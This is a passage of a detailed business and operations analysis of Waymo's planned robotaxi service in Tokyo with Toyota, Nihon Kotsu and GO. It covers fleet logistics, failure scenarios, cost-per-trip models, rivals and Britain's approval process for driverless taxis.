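Nihon Kotsu already manages and services the test cars, so it has experience with depot work. GO, which Asia Times called Japan's most popular taxi app, brings the customers. Its users will be able to hail a Waymo or an ordinary taxi without installing anything new.

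Charging will take more planning than it does for a test fleet. Each bZ4X needs about 60 kWh a day, on the earlier assumptions that it drives 215 km a day and its driving system draws 1 kW. A fleet of 100 cars would need nine or ten rapid chargers running for six hours every night, and someone to plug the cars in. 环球网 says Waymo is also supplying "operating infrastructure", which might include the chargers.

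Busier cars would need to charge during the day as well. In late 2024, Waymo's American fleet of about 700 cars drove about a million miles a week, or roughly 330 km per car per day. A bZ4X would use about 80 kWh to drive that far each day, slightly more than its battery holds.

### Jaguars, Toyotas or both

The companies have not said which cars the first riders will travel in. Waymo did not name a model in its September statement. Toyota did not mention Nihon Kotsu or GO in its October announcement, and gave the location of the first bZ4X operations only as Japan.

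News On Japan reported that Toyota and Waymo had yet to decide where their bZ4X robotaxis would run. Herger wrote that the partnership aims to have a fleet of them in Tokyo by 2027, but may have assumed that a Waymo fleet in Japan would be in Tokyo.

The first riders will most likely travel in Jaguars. Waymo has been driving them in Tokyo since April 2025, while the bZ4X still needs its own tests, readiness review and permits. The Road to Autonomy also expected Jaguars to be the first cars in service, though it wrote that before Toyota had announced a model.

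The Tokyo plan doesn't depend on the Takaoka plant, because Waymo could fill the whole 100-car fleet with Jaguars. If it still has about 25 in Tokyo, it would need 75 more. That is about 2% of the roughly 3,700 it owns, and it can spare them as Ojais replace Jaguars in American cities.

But it would be odd to ship ageing Jaguars across the Pacific while Toyota was building new cars in Aichi. Toyotas could join the Tokyo service once they are ready and gradually replace the Jaguars. Waymo might prefer to switch quickly, since running two models would mean stocking two sets of parts for a small fleet. If the launch slipped to the very end of 2027 or later, Waymo might skip the Jaguars and open with only Toyotas.

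The bZ4X fleet could also run outside Tokyo. Toyota's Nakajima told reporters that the company wanted to bring freedom of mobility to "as many regions as possible", according to News On Japan. In Waymo's *New beginnings in Japan* (2025), GO's Nakajima had described GO as a national service that could help take robotaxis beyond Tokyo. A fleet in Nagoya, near Toyota's headquarters, would fit both statements, but neither man mentioned the city.

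It is equally unclear whether Nihon Kotsu and GO have any part in the bZ4X. If the Toyotas go to Tokyo, Waymo would have little reason to build a second set of depots for them. In another city, Waymo could keep GO for bookings and choose a different taxi company to look after the cars.

### One trip at night

Waymo gives the example of a customer who opens the app late at night, after the subway has closed. Suppose she is leaving a restaurant in Nishi-Azabu, in Minato ward, at 12:50 a.m. and wants to go home to Kiba, in Kōtō ward, about nine kilometres away. The details are invented, but Waymo will have to deal with each of the problems described below.

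#### Booking and pick-up

The app first checks that both addresses are inside the operating domain. Waymo tested in parts of both wards, but it has not published a service area. If the last 300 metres to her flat are outside the domain, the app must show this before she books.

The restaurant is on a one-way street four metres wide, with no room to stop. A human driver would probably pull up anyway, put on the hazard lights and pick the passenger up in 20 seconds. The software has to stop legally, which rules out anywhere within five metres of a junction or pedestrian crossing, so the app directs her to a wider road 100 metres away. The walk is a small nuisance for her, but it could make the service unusable for someone who walks with a stick.

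If a delivery lorry is parked in the chosen pickup spot, the car can wait behind it and block the lane, circle back, or send the passenger to another spot. Circling back may take five minutes in a district full of one-way streets. Waymo will need to learn which spots stay free at which hours, as a good taxi driver does.

Passengers in a Jaguar have to close the door themselves, which people used to Japanese taxis may forget to do. The bZ4X's automatic doors would solve this.

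#### A question for remote assistance

On the way, the car comes to night roadworks. A guard with a glowing baton is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. The software recognises the guard but can't confirm that the signal is meant for the car, so it stops the car and sends a question to remote assistance.

An assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the car may use the other lane. If this takes a minute on a road that carries 600 vehicles an hour in the car's direction, ten vehicles will be waiting behind the car.

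The assistant needs to understand Japanese roadworks signs and what guards usually mean by their signals. Waymo has not said whether its assistants for Tokyo will work in Japan or abroad.

#### A stalled car

Suppose a fault stops the car in the left lane two kilometres from Kiba. Support staff talk to the passenger through the car's speakers and tell her when it is safe to get out. A recovery crew five kilometres away, averaging 20 km/h, takes 15 minutes to reach her.

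The passenger doesn't have to wait for the crew, because GO can send an ordinary taxi to finish the trip, which is an advantage of launching inside an existing taxi app. The stopped car is the bigger problem, since it blocks the lane until the crew can restart or move it.

#### Drop-off

Without the fault, she would have reached Kiba at about half past one, possibly asleep. A taxi driver can wake her. A Waymo can play a sound and have somebody talk to her, but if she doesn't respond, a person has to go to the car. That could take as long as responding to a breakdown, and it will happen more often on a Friday night.

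After a passenger gets out, there is no driver to check the back seat. The next passenger may find a forgotten umbrella or a mess unless cabin cameras detect it and the car returns to the depot. Nihon Kotsu's cleaners could therefore affect what passengers think of the service almost as much as Waymo's software does.

### American failures that matter most in Tokyo

The failure most worth studying happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for confirmation to remote assistance. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

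A fleet of 100 could run into the same problem. If 80 cars asked for help at the same moment and four assistants each took a minute per answer, the last car would wait 20 minutes. On an ordinary day, four assistants might be more than enough. Waymo can reduce the risk by letting the software decide more and by adding staff in an emergency, but adding staff takes time.

Tokyo is more exposed to large earthquakes than San Francisco, and one could cut power and mobile networks at the same time. Drivers in Japan are told to pull over to the left in a strong quake and, if they have to abandon the car, to leave it unlocked with the key inside so that emergency crews can move it. A driverless car needs an equivalent, such as a way for firefighters to release the brakes without calling Waymo, but the companies have not described one.

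Two of the failures from 2026 also matter in Tokyo. The recall over police hand signals is relevant because the city has many guards directing traffic around roadworks. A robotaxi could also block an ambulance, as a Waymo did in Austin, because many Tokyo streets are too narrow for an ambulance to get past a stopped car.

### What 100 cars could carry

Waymo's American figures give a rough idea of how many trips a Tokyo fleet could make. Daily trips per car are weekly trips divided by seven and then by the number of cars. For each date, the trip and fleet figures come from within a few weeks of each other.

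| Date | Trips per week | Cars | Trips per car per day | Trips per day for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 175,000 | 700 | 36 | 3,600 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 24 | 2,400 |
| September 2026 | 500,000 | 4,000 | 18 | 1,800 |

The apparent fall by half may have several causes. Waymo has been adding cars quickly, and new cities need time to attract riders. Trips may also have become longer as the service areas grew. The latest figure is probably too low, because Waymo reported "over half a million" trips a week both in March 2026, when it served 10 cities, and in September, when it served 15. If the true total had reached 600,000 a week, each car would be making 21 trips a day.

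A sensible central estimate for Tokyo is 1,800 trips a day, or about 650,000 a year. Dense demand could raise that towards the 2024 rate, while slow traffic and awkward pick-ups would lower it.

That is very little for Tokyo, which has about 40,000 taxis, including those of owner-drivers. If they average 15 trips a day, allowing for cars that are off the road, they make 600,000 trips a day. Waymo's 100 cars would be 0.25% of the fleet and make 0.3% of the trips, or 0.6% at the 2024 rate. To reach 5% of trips at the current rate, Waymo would need nearly 1,700 cars, roughly enough to justify a production line at Takaoka.

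A daily average also doesn't show what happens when demand is highest. If 80 of the 100 cars are available just after the last trains and each trip takes half an hour, including the drive to the passenger, the fleet can serve 160 bookings an hour across central Tokyo. Most people who open the app then would still take an ordinary taxi, so Waymo may have to start with a much smaller area than the seven wards to keep waiting times short.

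### Demand, drivers and the taxi trade

Tokyo's taxis were often full at peak times, and record numbers of tourists were adding to the demand, according to Unseen Japan's *Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit Tokyo Streets on a Test Run in 2025*. Tourists are a natural market for robotaxis because they can enter their destination in an app instead of explaining an address in Japanese.

The companies present the service mainly as a response to an ageing population and a lack of drivers, and Teeling (2026), in *Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis*, also cited the shortage. Japan's taxi companies lost roughly a fifth of their drivers between 2019 and 2023, as many older drivers left during the pandemic. Since April 2024, the government has let taxi companies use ordinary people driving their own cars at times and places where taxis are scarce.

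But 100 cars will hardly affect the shortage. A taxi that works most of the day needs at least two drivers, so the fleet would replace perhaps 200 to 300 drivers, and it would need cleaners, recovery crews and remote staff. It would work in the centre of Tokyo, which already has trains and thousands of taxis. The worst gaps are in small towns, where an older person who gives up driving may have no other transport. An older passenger may also need a driver's help with a wheelchair or shopping, which a robotaxi can't give.

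The stronger reason for Nihon Kotsu to join is that many of today's drivers will have retired by the late 2030s. A company that wants driverless cars by then has to learn how to run them before it depends on them, so joining makes sense even if the first 100 cars add almost nothing to Nihon Kotsu's capacity.

Japan's taxi trade has less reason to fight Waymo than if Waymo had arrived alone, because Tokyo's largest taxi company looks after the cars and GO sells rides in both conventional taxis and Waymos. Yoichi Kise, president of East Japan Railway, has also supported Waymo. He spoke as a guest when the Tokyo tests began in April 2025 and praised Waymo's choice of the city.

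Owner-drivers and small companies gain nothing from this arrangement, but for now they would lose very little, because a 0.3% share of trips is too small to notice in their takings. Their attitude could change if the fleet reached a few thousand cars, or if GO began sending the best late-night trips to Waymos first. GO has not published a rule for choosing between a Waymo and a taxi when both are near a customer.

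### Rivals in Japan

Waymo is one of several companies preparing robotaxis in Japan. None of the rivals in this table had announced a paid driverless taxi service by the dates given.

| Companies | Plan | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Wayve and Nissan | Nissan Leafs with Wayve's software, booked through Uber | Tokyo pilot scheduled for late 2026 |
| Tier IV and Newmo | Robotaxis using Japanese open-source software | Partnership announced in July 2025 |
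| Nuro | Has not announced a taxi service in Tokyo | Testing in Tokyo in 2026 |

The Uber project is the closest competitor. Wayve, a British company, supplies the driving system, and the three partners signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2026. Just Auto reported that their taxi company, Hinomaru Kotsu, will handle depots, cleaning, maintenance, inspections and charging. Waymo's partners have not published as clear a division of the daily work. If the pilot starts on time, it will begin before Waymo's service. However, it may still have a person at the wheel, and Wayve has much less experience than Waymo with driverless operation.

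Toyota's claim to a "first" would also fail if Uber's Leafs carried the public without a driver before the Toyotas did, because the Leaf is a mass-produced car too, and Nissan builds it in Tochigi Prefecture.

Tier IV and Newmo, a mobility start-up, are developing a "made-in-Japan" robotaxi service (Automotive World, *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service*). They are building their driving system around Autoware, open-source software that anyone may use and adapt (Payne, 2025, *TIER IV, Newmo made-in-Japan robotaxis*). This approach could appeal to a government worried about foreign control of automated driving. It might also suit towns that Waymo would consider too small, because a local operator could adapt the software itself. But Tier IV has driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, and open code doesn't reduce the testing each area needs.

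Nuro has an American driving system and backing from Uber and NVIDIA, so it could become a second supplier to Uber in Tokyo if Wayve fell behind. This is speculation, because Nuro's tests there don't commit it to a taxi service.

Robotaxi plans can also be cancelled. Honda, General Motors and GM's self-driving company, Cruise, planned to start a driverless taxi service in central Tokyo in early 2026, using a purpose-built vehicle. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and the Tokyo service never opened. Waymo is in a much stronger position because it already runs a large paid service in the United States and has had cars on Tokyo's roads for more than a year and a half.

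## What a driverless taxi costs and who might earn from it

Waymo can afford to lose money on 100 cars in Tokyo, but not on many thousands, so the number of bZ4Xs it eventually orders will depend heavily on what each trip costs.

### The parts of the cost

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs about $125,000 and a finished Jaguar about $200,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*. The base vehicle reportedly costs $38,000 for the Ojai and $75,000 for the Jaguar. Rallies' *Waymo’s Ojai Robotaxi Slashes Sensors 42% and Costs $75K Versus $150K+ Jaguars* gives $75,000 for a finished Ojai, probably by mistake, since that is the difference between Morgan Stanley's two estimates.

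According to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026), Waymo says its sixth-generation driving hardware costs less than $20,000 per car, less than half the previous cost. Adding that to the base Ojai gives $58,000 at most, which leaves at least $67,000 of Morgan Stanley's estimate unexplained. Import duty might account for $10,000 to $20,000. The rest would have to cover installation, testing, shipping and perhaps parts that Waymo doesn't count as driving hardware. The $20,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of turning a car into a robotaxi.

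Figures for running costs are less reliable. The website Live in the Future combined American estimates for each item, assuming that a car drives 120 miles a day and lasts four years. The total for an Ojai is about $45,700 a year, or $1.04 a mile. The consultancy McKinsey estimates about $8 a mile, according to All About Industries. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* puts local operations alone at $4.14 a mile, about half the total. These include mapping, validation and launching in a new city, which Live in the Future leaves out and which cost a great deal per mile while fleets are small.

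| Part | Published figure | Who produced it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $38,000 for the Ojai; over $50,000 for the IONIQ 5 | Press reports; Rallies for the IONIQ 5 |
| Driving hardware | Under $20,000 | Waymo, which wants investors to see its costs falling |
| Finished Ojai | $125,000 | Morgan Stanley, which sells research and services to investors |
| Charging | $1,825 a year | Live in the Future; no known stake |
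| Repair | $4,000 a year | The same |
| Cleaning and operations | $5,000 a year | The same |
| Remote staff | $1,867 a year | The same |
| Insurance | $8,000 a year | The same |
| Depot, mapping and local launch | $4.14 a mile, including other local costs | McKinsey, which sells advice to the industry |
| Software development | No separate figure | Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of other businesses |

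The figure for remote staff looks low because it equals a $56,000 salary shared among 30 cars, which would pay for one shift but not for round-the-clock cover.

Empty driving adds to most of these costs without bringing in a fare. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week without a human driver in late November 2026, while the company still reported "over half a million" weekly trips. That is an average of at most 12 miles (19 km) per trip, including empty driving. Waymo has not said how much of that distance is driven empty.

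### One bZ4X in Tokyo

This example uses the tariff that Tokyo taxis adopted in November 2022 of ¥500 for the first 1.096 km and ¥100 for each further 255 metres. An 8 km trip costs ¥3,300, or ¥3,000 without the 10% consumption tax. Night surcharges, slow traffic or a later fare rise would add to that.

The other assumptions are:

- A dollar is worth ¥150.

- Each car makes 18 trips a day, the rate estimated earlier for Waymo's American fleet, and drives 4 km empty for each one. That comes to 6,570 trips and 78,840 km a year.

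- A finished car costs ¥15 million ($100,000), slightly less than Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai without the duty. This includes ¥5.5 million for the base bZ4X and ¥3 million for the driving hardware.

- The car lasts five years and is then worth nothing. Waymo pays 9% interest on half the purchase price, the average amount it owes over that time.

- A fleet of 100 cars needs 80 employees, each costing ¥6 million a year. Of these, 20 do remote assistance (enough for four on duty at any time), 20 recover stopped cars, 30 clean and charge, and ten manage the service or help customers.

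- Insurance and repair cost the same as in the American estimates.

- The car uses 60 kWh a day at ¥25 per kWh.

- A depot space with a share of a charger costs ¥800,000 a year.

- GO keeps 10% of the fare before tax.

| Cost | Per year | Per trip | Per km driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and driving hardware | ¥3,000,000 | ¥457 | ¥38 |
| Interest | ¥675,000 | ¥103 | ¥9 |
| Charging | ¥547,500 | ¥83 | ¥7 |
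| Insurance | ¥1,200,000 | ¥183 | ¥15 |
| Repair | ¥600,000 | ¥91 | ¥8 |
| Staff | ¥4,800,000 | ¥731 | ¥61 |
| Depot | ¥800,000 | ¥122 | ¥10 |
| Booking | ¥1,971,000 | ¥300 | ¥25 |
| Total (rounded) | ¥13,590,000 | ¥2,070 | ¥172 |

Each trip would therefore bring in ¥930 more than it costs, or about ¥6.1 million ($41,000) per car per year. The cost per kilometre rises to ¥259 if only kilometres with a passenger on board are counted, because the car drives a third of its distance empty.

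The example leaves out the cost of getting the service running. If mapping Tokyo and validating the cars there cost a hypothetical ¥3 billion ($20 million), spreading that over 100 cars and five years would add ¥913 a trip and use up almost all of the surplus. At McKinsey's figure of $8 a mile, a trip would cost about ¥8,950, three times the fare. McKinsey projects $1.32 a mile for 2035, which would bring the cost of a trip below ¥1,500.

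### Which assumptions matter most

The next table halves and doubles three of the assumptions, one at a time. The central result is ¥2,070.

| Assumption | Half | Cost per trip | Double | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the finished car | ¥7.5 million | ¥1,790 | ¥30 million | ¥2,630 |
| Staff per car | 0.4 | ¥1,700 | 1.6 | ¥2,800 |
| Trips per day | 9 | ¥3,660 | 36 | ¥1,270 |

The number of trips matters most, because the car, staff, insurance and depot cost about the same whether the car is busy or idle. The car breaks even at between 11 and 12 trips a day. The result for 36 trips is somewhat too favourable, since more trips mean more cleaning, and the car would have to last almost 790,000 km.

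Even a robotaxi as expensive as a Jaguar, at ¥30 million, would cover these costs at 18 trips a day. Doubling the price of the driving hardware from ¥3 million to ¥6 million would add only ¥112 a trip. Cheaper sensors help, but Waymo would gain more if each car carried a few more passengers a day.

Staffing will probably be the main problem in the first year. A service needs people on duty around the clock even when it has few cars. If 25 cars needed 50 employees, the cost would rise to about ¥3,160 a trip, more than the fare before tax.

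### Against a human driver

The driver is the main cost of a human-driven taxi. If a Tokyo driver gets 55% of the fare before tax, and the company pays social insurance equal to another 15% of that pay, the driver costs about ¥1,900 a trip. The car, fuel, insurance, repairs and depot add ¥500, and booking adds the same ¥300, for a total of ¥2,700.

Even without a driver, the robotaxi would be only ¥630 cheaper, because it needs other staff and the car costs much more than an ordinary taxi. At about one and a half employees per car, the robotaxi would no longer be cheaper.

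In a quiet month, a taxi company that pays its drivers a share of the takings pays them less, at least until their pay falls to the minimum wage. A robotaxi's costs hardly change, so its owner bears nearly all of the drop in revenue. This could make Nihon Kotsu reluctant to own the cars, even if it is willing to clean them.

### What factory integration could save

No published figure exists for what Toyota and Waymo will save by fitting the hardware at Takaoka. A rough estimate is $5,000 to $10,000 per car, compared with sending it to Arizona and back to Japan. It assumes that factory fitting saves:

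- 40 to 80 hours of labour at $60 an hour;

- $2,000 to $4,000 in shipping;

- $600 to $1,200 in brackets and discarded parts.

Over five years, the saving is ¥28 to ¥56 a trip, or at most 3% of the cost in Tokyo. That is worth having on thousands of cars, but it would not make an unprofitable taxi profitable.

### Waymo's losses and its lenders

Waymo also has to pay for its software. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that also includes an internet provider and other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier (Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

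If Waymo caused that entire loss, the loss averaged about $315 per trip across roughly 6.5 million trips in the quarter. Much of the money presumably goes on engineers, computing and new cities rather than on the trips themselves, but riders or investors have to pay for it eventually.

Alphabet's Other Bets division lost $5.95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a total that uses figures for the earlier quarters from FutureSearch's *What will Alphabet report as Other Bets segment operating loss*. It lost $7.51 billion in all of 2025, according to Parameter's *Waymo deploys next gen robotaxis as company targets one million weekly rides*, including a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo stock awards. Without that charge, the 2025 loss was about $5.4 billion, less than the loss for the first nine months of 2026.

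If each car earned the surplus in the Tokyo example, Waymo would need nearly 200,000 cars to cover a loss of that size every year. This is only a rough illustration, because fares differ between cities and other businesses contribute to the loss, but it shows why Waymo is trying to grow so fast.

The Next Web puts Waymo's estimated revenue at $350 million a year. At half a million trips a week, that would be about $13.50 a trip, which seems low for an American taxi ride. Either the estimate is out of date or Waymo discounts heavily.

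Investors have been willing to wait for a return. In February, Waymo announced in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The Next Web's figure of $110 billion is probably the valuation before the new money. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), $13 billion came from Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, so the round shows less confidence from outside investors than its size suggests.

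In October, Waymo borrowed money for the first time, a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Waymo reportedly pays 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). With a benchmark of 3.75%, interest would be 9%, or $450 million a year, more than The Next Web's estimate of Waymo's revenue. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth* described Waymo as "EBITDA-negative", meaning that it loses money even before counting interest, tax and the falling value of its cars.

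Waymo plans to use part of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). At $125,000 each, the extra 16,000 cars would cost $2 billion, which Waymo can pay. Getting them on the road is harder, because Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to Yicai's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍* (2026), but the recalls of 20 November covered only 4,488. To reach that target, it would have to add about 3,500 cars in six weeks.

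### What analysts doubted in 2025

When Toyota and Waymo announced their first agreement, Sam Abuelsamid of the research firm Telemetry said "no one has figured out a business model yet that works for this". He suggested Waymo needed another source of income and might find it by licensing its technology to Toyota, according to Automotive News' *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025). Morgan Stanley was more enthusiastic, calling the partnership "a formidable combination". Augustin Wegscheider of Boston Consulting Group saw a good case for carmakers to invest in self-driving private cars, but expected Level 4 versions to take some time.

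Waymo's growth since then is strong evidence of demand. But Abuelsamid's objection was about profit, and Alphabet's accounts don't yet disprove it, as Other Bets is losing more than it did then. The licensing income has not appeared either.

Growth may also have slowed. Waymo wanted to reach a million paid trips a week by the end of 2026, about twice the number it has been reporting. The actual number is probably higher than reported, because FutureSearch says weekly miles rose by about 50% between the second quarter and late November. If trips haven't risen too, the cars are driving further for each fare, which would raise the cost per trip.

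### Pony.ai's profit per car

Pony.ai is closer to showing that a robotaxi can pay for itself. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports the company's claim that each of its cars in Guangzhou covers its own costs. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, says the same about its cars in Wuhan.

Such a calculation normally compares a car's fares with the direct cost of running it and leaves out research and head office. The Tokyo example does the same, so its surplus is the same kind of figure as the one Pony.ai claims. A company can earn money on every car and still make a loss overall if it has too few cars to cover its engineers' salaries.

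Chinese companies have cheaper vehicles, too. Baidu's RT6 costs less than $30,000 to build, under a quarter of Morgan Stanley's figure for the Ojai. Tokyo's higher fares should make up for some of this difference, but Waymo also has to pay Japanese wages and rents.

Estimates of cost per car also tend to leave out rare, expensive days. In March 2026, many Apollo Go cars stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads with passengers inside, and the authorities temporarily tightened supervision. A fleet that barely breaks even in a normal month would lose money in a month with such a stoppage.

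### How Toyota could earn

Toyota and Waymo have not published how they will pay each other, but other robotaxi deals show some of the possibilities.

#### Selling the cars

A simple sale would resemble Waymo's arrangement with Hyundai. Electrek put that deal at 50,000 IONIQ 5s, although the companies gave no number when they announced it. At $50,000 each, those cars would bring Hyundai $2.5 billion.

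If Toyota sold the bZ4X for ¥12 million each, with Waymo supplying the driving hardware separately, 5,000 cars would bring in ¥60 billion, or about 0.1% of Toyota's annual revenue of close to ¥50 trillion. Toyota would get its money early, and the amount would not depend on how well the taxis did later.

#### Service and parts

Robotaxis wear out tyres, brakes and doors much faster than private cars. If repairs cost ¥600,000 per car each year, as assumed, 5,000 cars would bring Toyota and its dealers ¥3 billion a year, minus the value of any repairs Nihon Kotsu or Waymo did in their own workshops. This income would be steady, but Toyota might have to guarantee that the cars stay on the road, and pay when they don't.

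#### Finance

Toyota could also lease the cars through its finance business, which can borrow much more cheaply than Waymo. If the interest rate fell from 9% to 3%, the interest in the Tokyo example would drop from ¥103 to ¥34 a trip. That ¥69 saving is larger than the highest estimate of the saving from factory integration.

The Chinese joint venture already leases its cars to Pony.ai in this way. Leasing is riskier than selling for the car's owner. If a robotaxi on a five-year lease became outdated after three years, Toyota could be left with a car that nobody else wants.

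#### A share of fares

If Toyota made a 10% profit on a ¥12 million car, it would earn ¥1.2 million. At 18 trips a day, a 5% share of the car's fares would bring in about ¥4.9 million over five years, four times as much. Toyota's share of the profits from the Chinese venture gives it a similar interest in how busy the taxis are.

Waymo has little reason to offer Toyota such a share unless it gets something in return, such as a lower price for the car or help paying for the factory work. A simple sale with a service contract is the most likely arrangement at first, because the companies don't yet know how many trips a bZ4X can make in Tokyo.

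### How Waymo could earn

In the United States, Waymo sells rides in its own app and also works with Uber (Claims Journal, 2026). In Tokyo it has to share the fare with more companies. If Nihon Kotsu is responsible to passengers as the licensed taxi company, the fare may go to it first, and Waymo would get a fee per trip, kilometre or car.

In the Tokyo example, GO takes ¥300 of the ¥3,000. If Nihon Kotsu paid for the depot, charging, repair and all staff except remote assistance, and added a 10% margin, it would need about ¥930. Waymo would get the remaining ¥1,770 and have about ¥850 left after paying for the car, interest, insurance and remote assistance. That ¥850 would have to cover the cost of the software and any share for Toyota.

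Waymo could earn more steadily by charging for the Waymo Driver and letting someone else own the cars. It would give up some profit in good years, but it could grow without borrowing for every vehicle. Licensing the Waymo Driver for private Toyotas would also remove the need for a depot, cleaners or a taxi partner. However, Toyota would have to believe that buyers would pay for it, and Toyota is already developing its own system.

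Kunde reported that McKinsey expects the market for robotaxis and driverless shuttles to reach $190 billion to $430 billion by 2035, with 1 million to 2.5 million vehicles. That is more than $170,000 in revenue per vehicle per year, compared with about $131,000 in the Tokyo example. McKinsey includes shuttles, which carry more people, but reaching its forecast still appears to require busier vehicles or higher fares than in the Tokyo example.

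## Taking the car to the United Kingdom and other countries

Britain is the only export market that Toyota and Waymo have named for the bZ4X. The Japanese version of Toyota's announcement uses the phrase *Eikoku o hajime*, which literally means "beginning with the UK" but can also mean "the UK among others". Britain will probably come second, although the wording doesn't guarantee it.

The most likely reason for taking the car to the United Kingdom is its right-hand drive. Right-hand-drive cars are the norm in both Britain and Japan, as Jiji Press pointed out in its report on the announcement, *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*, so Toyota can send London almost the same car that it builds for Japan. Waymo will also need a new model there because Jaguar no longer makes the I-PACE.

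### Waymo's London programme

Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Riders will book in Waymo's own app, so no company will fill the role that GO has in Tokyo. Moove will handle charging and cleaning, as it already does in Phoenix and Miami, according to Fortune (2025).

People began driving Waymo's cars around London in December 2025, according to *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026). *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (Coast FM, 2026) reported that about 24 cars were still collecting data for maps at the end of January. On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had begun to drive themselves with trained specialists at the wheel. By then Waymo had tested them on a closed course, and its drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles on London roads, which it used to train the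 software in a simulated London.

The London cars are Jaguars with the fifth-generation system, like the ones in Tokyo. London's fleet had grown to 100 vehicles by June, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026), while the last published figure for Tokyo was 25. Waymo went from manual to autonomous driving in about four months in London, compared with at least five months, and possibly closer to a year, in Tokyo.

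Waymo has missed its early launch dates. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) gives Waymo's timetable as a passenger pilot in April 2026 and a commercial service in September. In January, Waymo told reporters that it would be fully operational in the last quarter of the year if regulators agreed. *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that Waymo had applied for a British licence by late August, but did not specify which one. At that point, no company had completed any of the three main approvals for a driverless service in London.

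### Uber and Wayve started first, with drivers

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Every car has a licensed driver behind the wheel, so this isn't a robotaxi service in the sense used here, although Hürriyet Daily News called it one in *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Wayve (2026) called it the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK.

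The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with Wayve's driving system. A customer who books an ordinary Uber may get one at no extra cost and can switch to a conventional car before it arrives. The cars can go anywhere in London except its airports, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

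*Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reported that the service started with 12 cars, alongside 45,000 drivers on the same app in London. At that size, it is closer to a public test than a rival to ordinary taxis.

TfL licensed the Fords as private hire vehicles, the British legal category for minicabs and Ubers. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explained that private hire rules require a licensed driver who stays ready to take over and is legally responsible for the whole journey. To remove the driver, Uber and Wayve would need the same approvals as Waymo. In the meantime, they can learn how passengers behave and where the cars can stop, while Waymo has been testing without passengers.

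### The British approvals

Britain distinguishes between trials, which have a safety driver, and pilots, which don't. A company running a trial follows a code of practice and does not need TfL's consent. A pilot needs several approvals, which the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out. The last row of this table shows the permanent system that will replace the pilot scheme.

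| Step | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Mainly the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) | The car meets the ordinary technical rules |
| Special order | VCA, for the transport secretary | The car may break certain rules, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended |
| Listing | Transport secretary | The car can safely and lawfully drive itself |
| Passenger permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), with TfL's consent in London | The company may carry passengers without a driver |
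| Full regime, due in late 2027 | Transport secretary | The car has a permanent authorisation and its operator has a licence |

The special order involves the most technical work. Waymo has to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", the same phrase that Japan's working group used. Examiners audit how the company develops and tests its software, then study its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. They also run spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

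The department based these checks on a draft of the United Nations rules that Japan expects to adopt around January 2027. Waymo could therefore reuse much of the evidence it prepares for the bZ4X in Japan. British examiners would still have to assess that evidence themselves, and Waymo would need to add evidence about British roads.

#### The passenger permit

The passenger permit comes from Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026. A permit lasts up to five years, and the government does not yet charge for it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

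An applicant has to explain how it will help disabled passengers, what happens to people in a stranded car, and how firefighters can stop and move the car. The DVSA also consults the police, other emergency services and road authorities. Once the service is running, the company must report any collision within 24 hours and keep track of its empty mileage. Waymo doesn't publish its empty mileage in the United States, so the DVSA might learn more about it than investors can.

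#### TfL's consent

The DVSA cannot issue a permit for London unless TfL agrees. TfL has six weeks to respond after the DVSA makes a formal request. TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide, but as of October it had not said when. Its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she didn't think TfL was "in a rush".

The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources in the *Financial Times* blamed TfL for the delay, but Kersley spoke to people at TfL and the companies and found several causes, including disputes inside TfL and the limits of the technology. His conclusion that the taxis would not arrive in 2026 now looks right, because TfL would have until 12 January to answer even a request made on 1 December.

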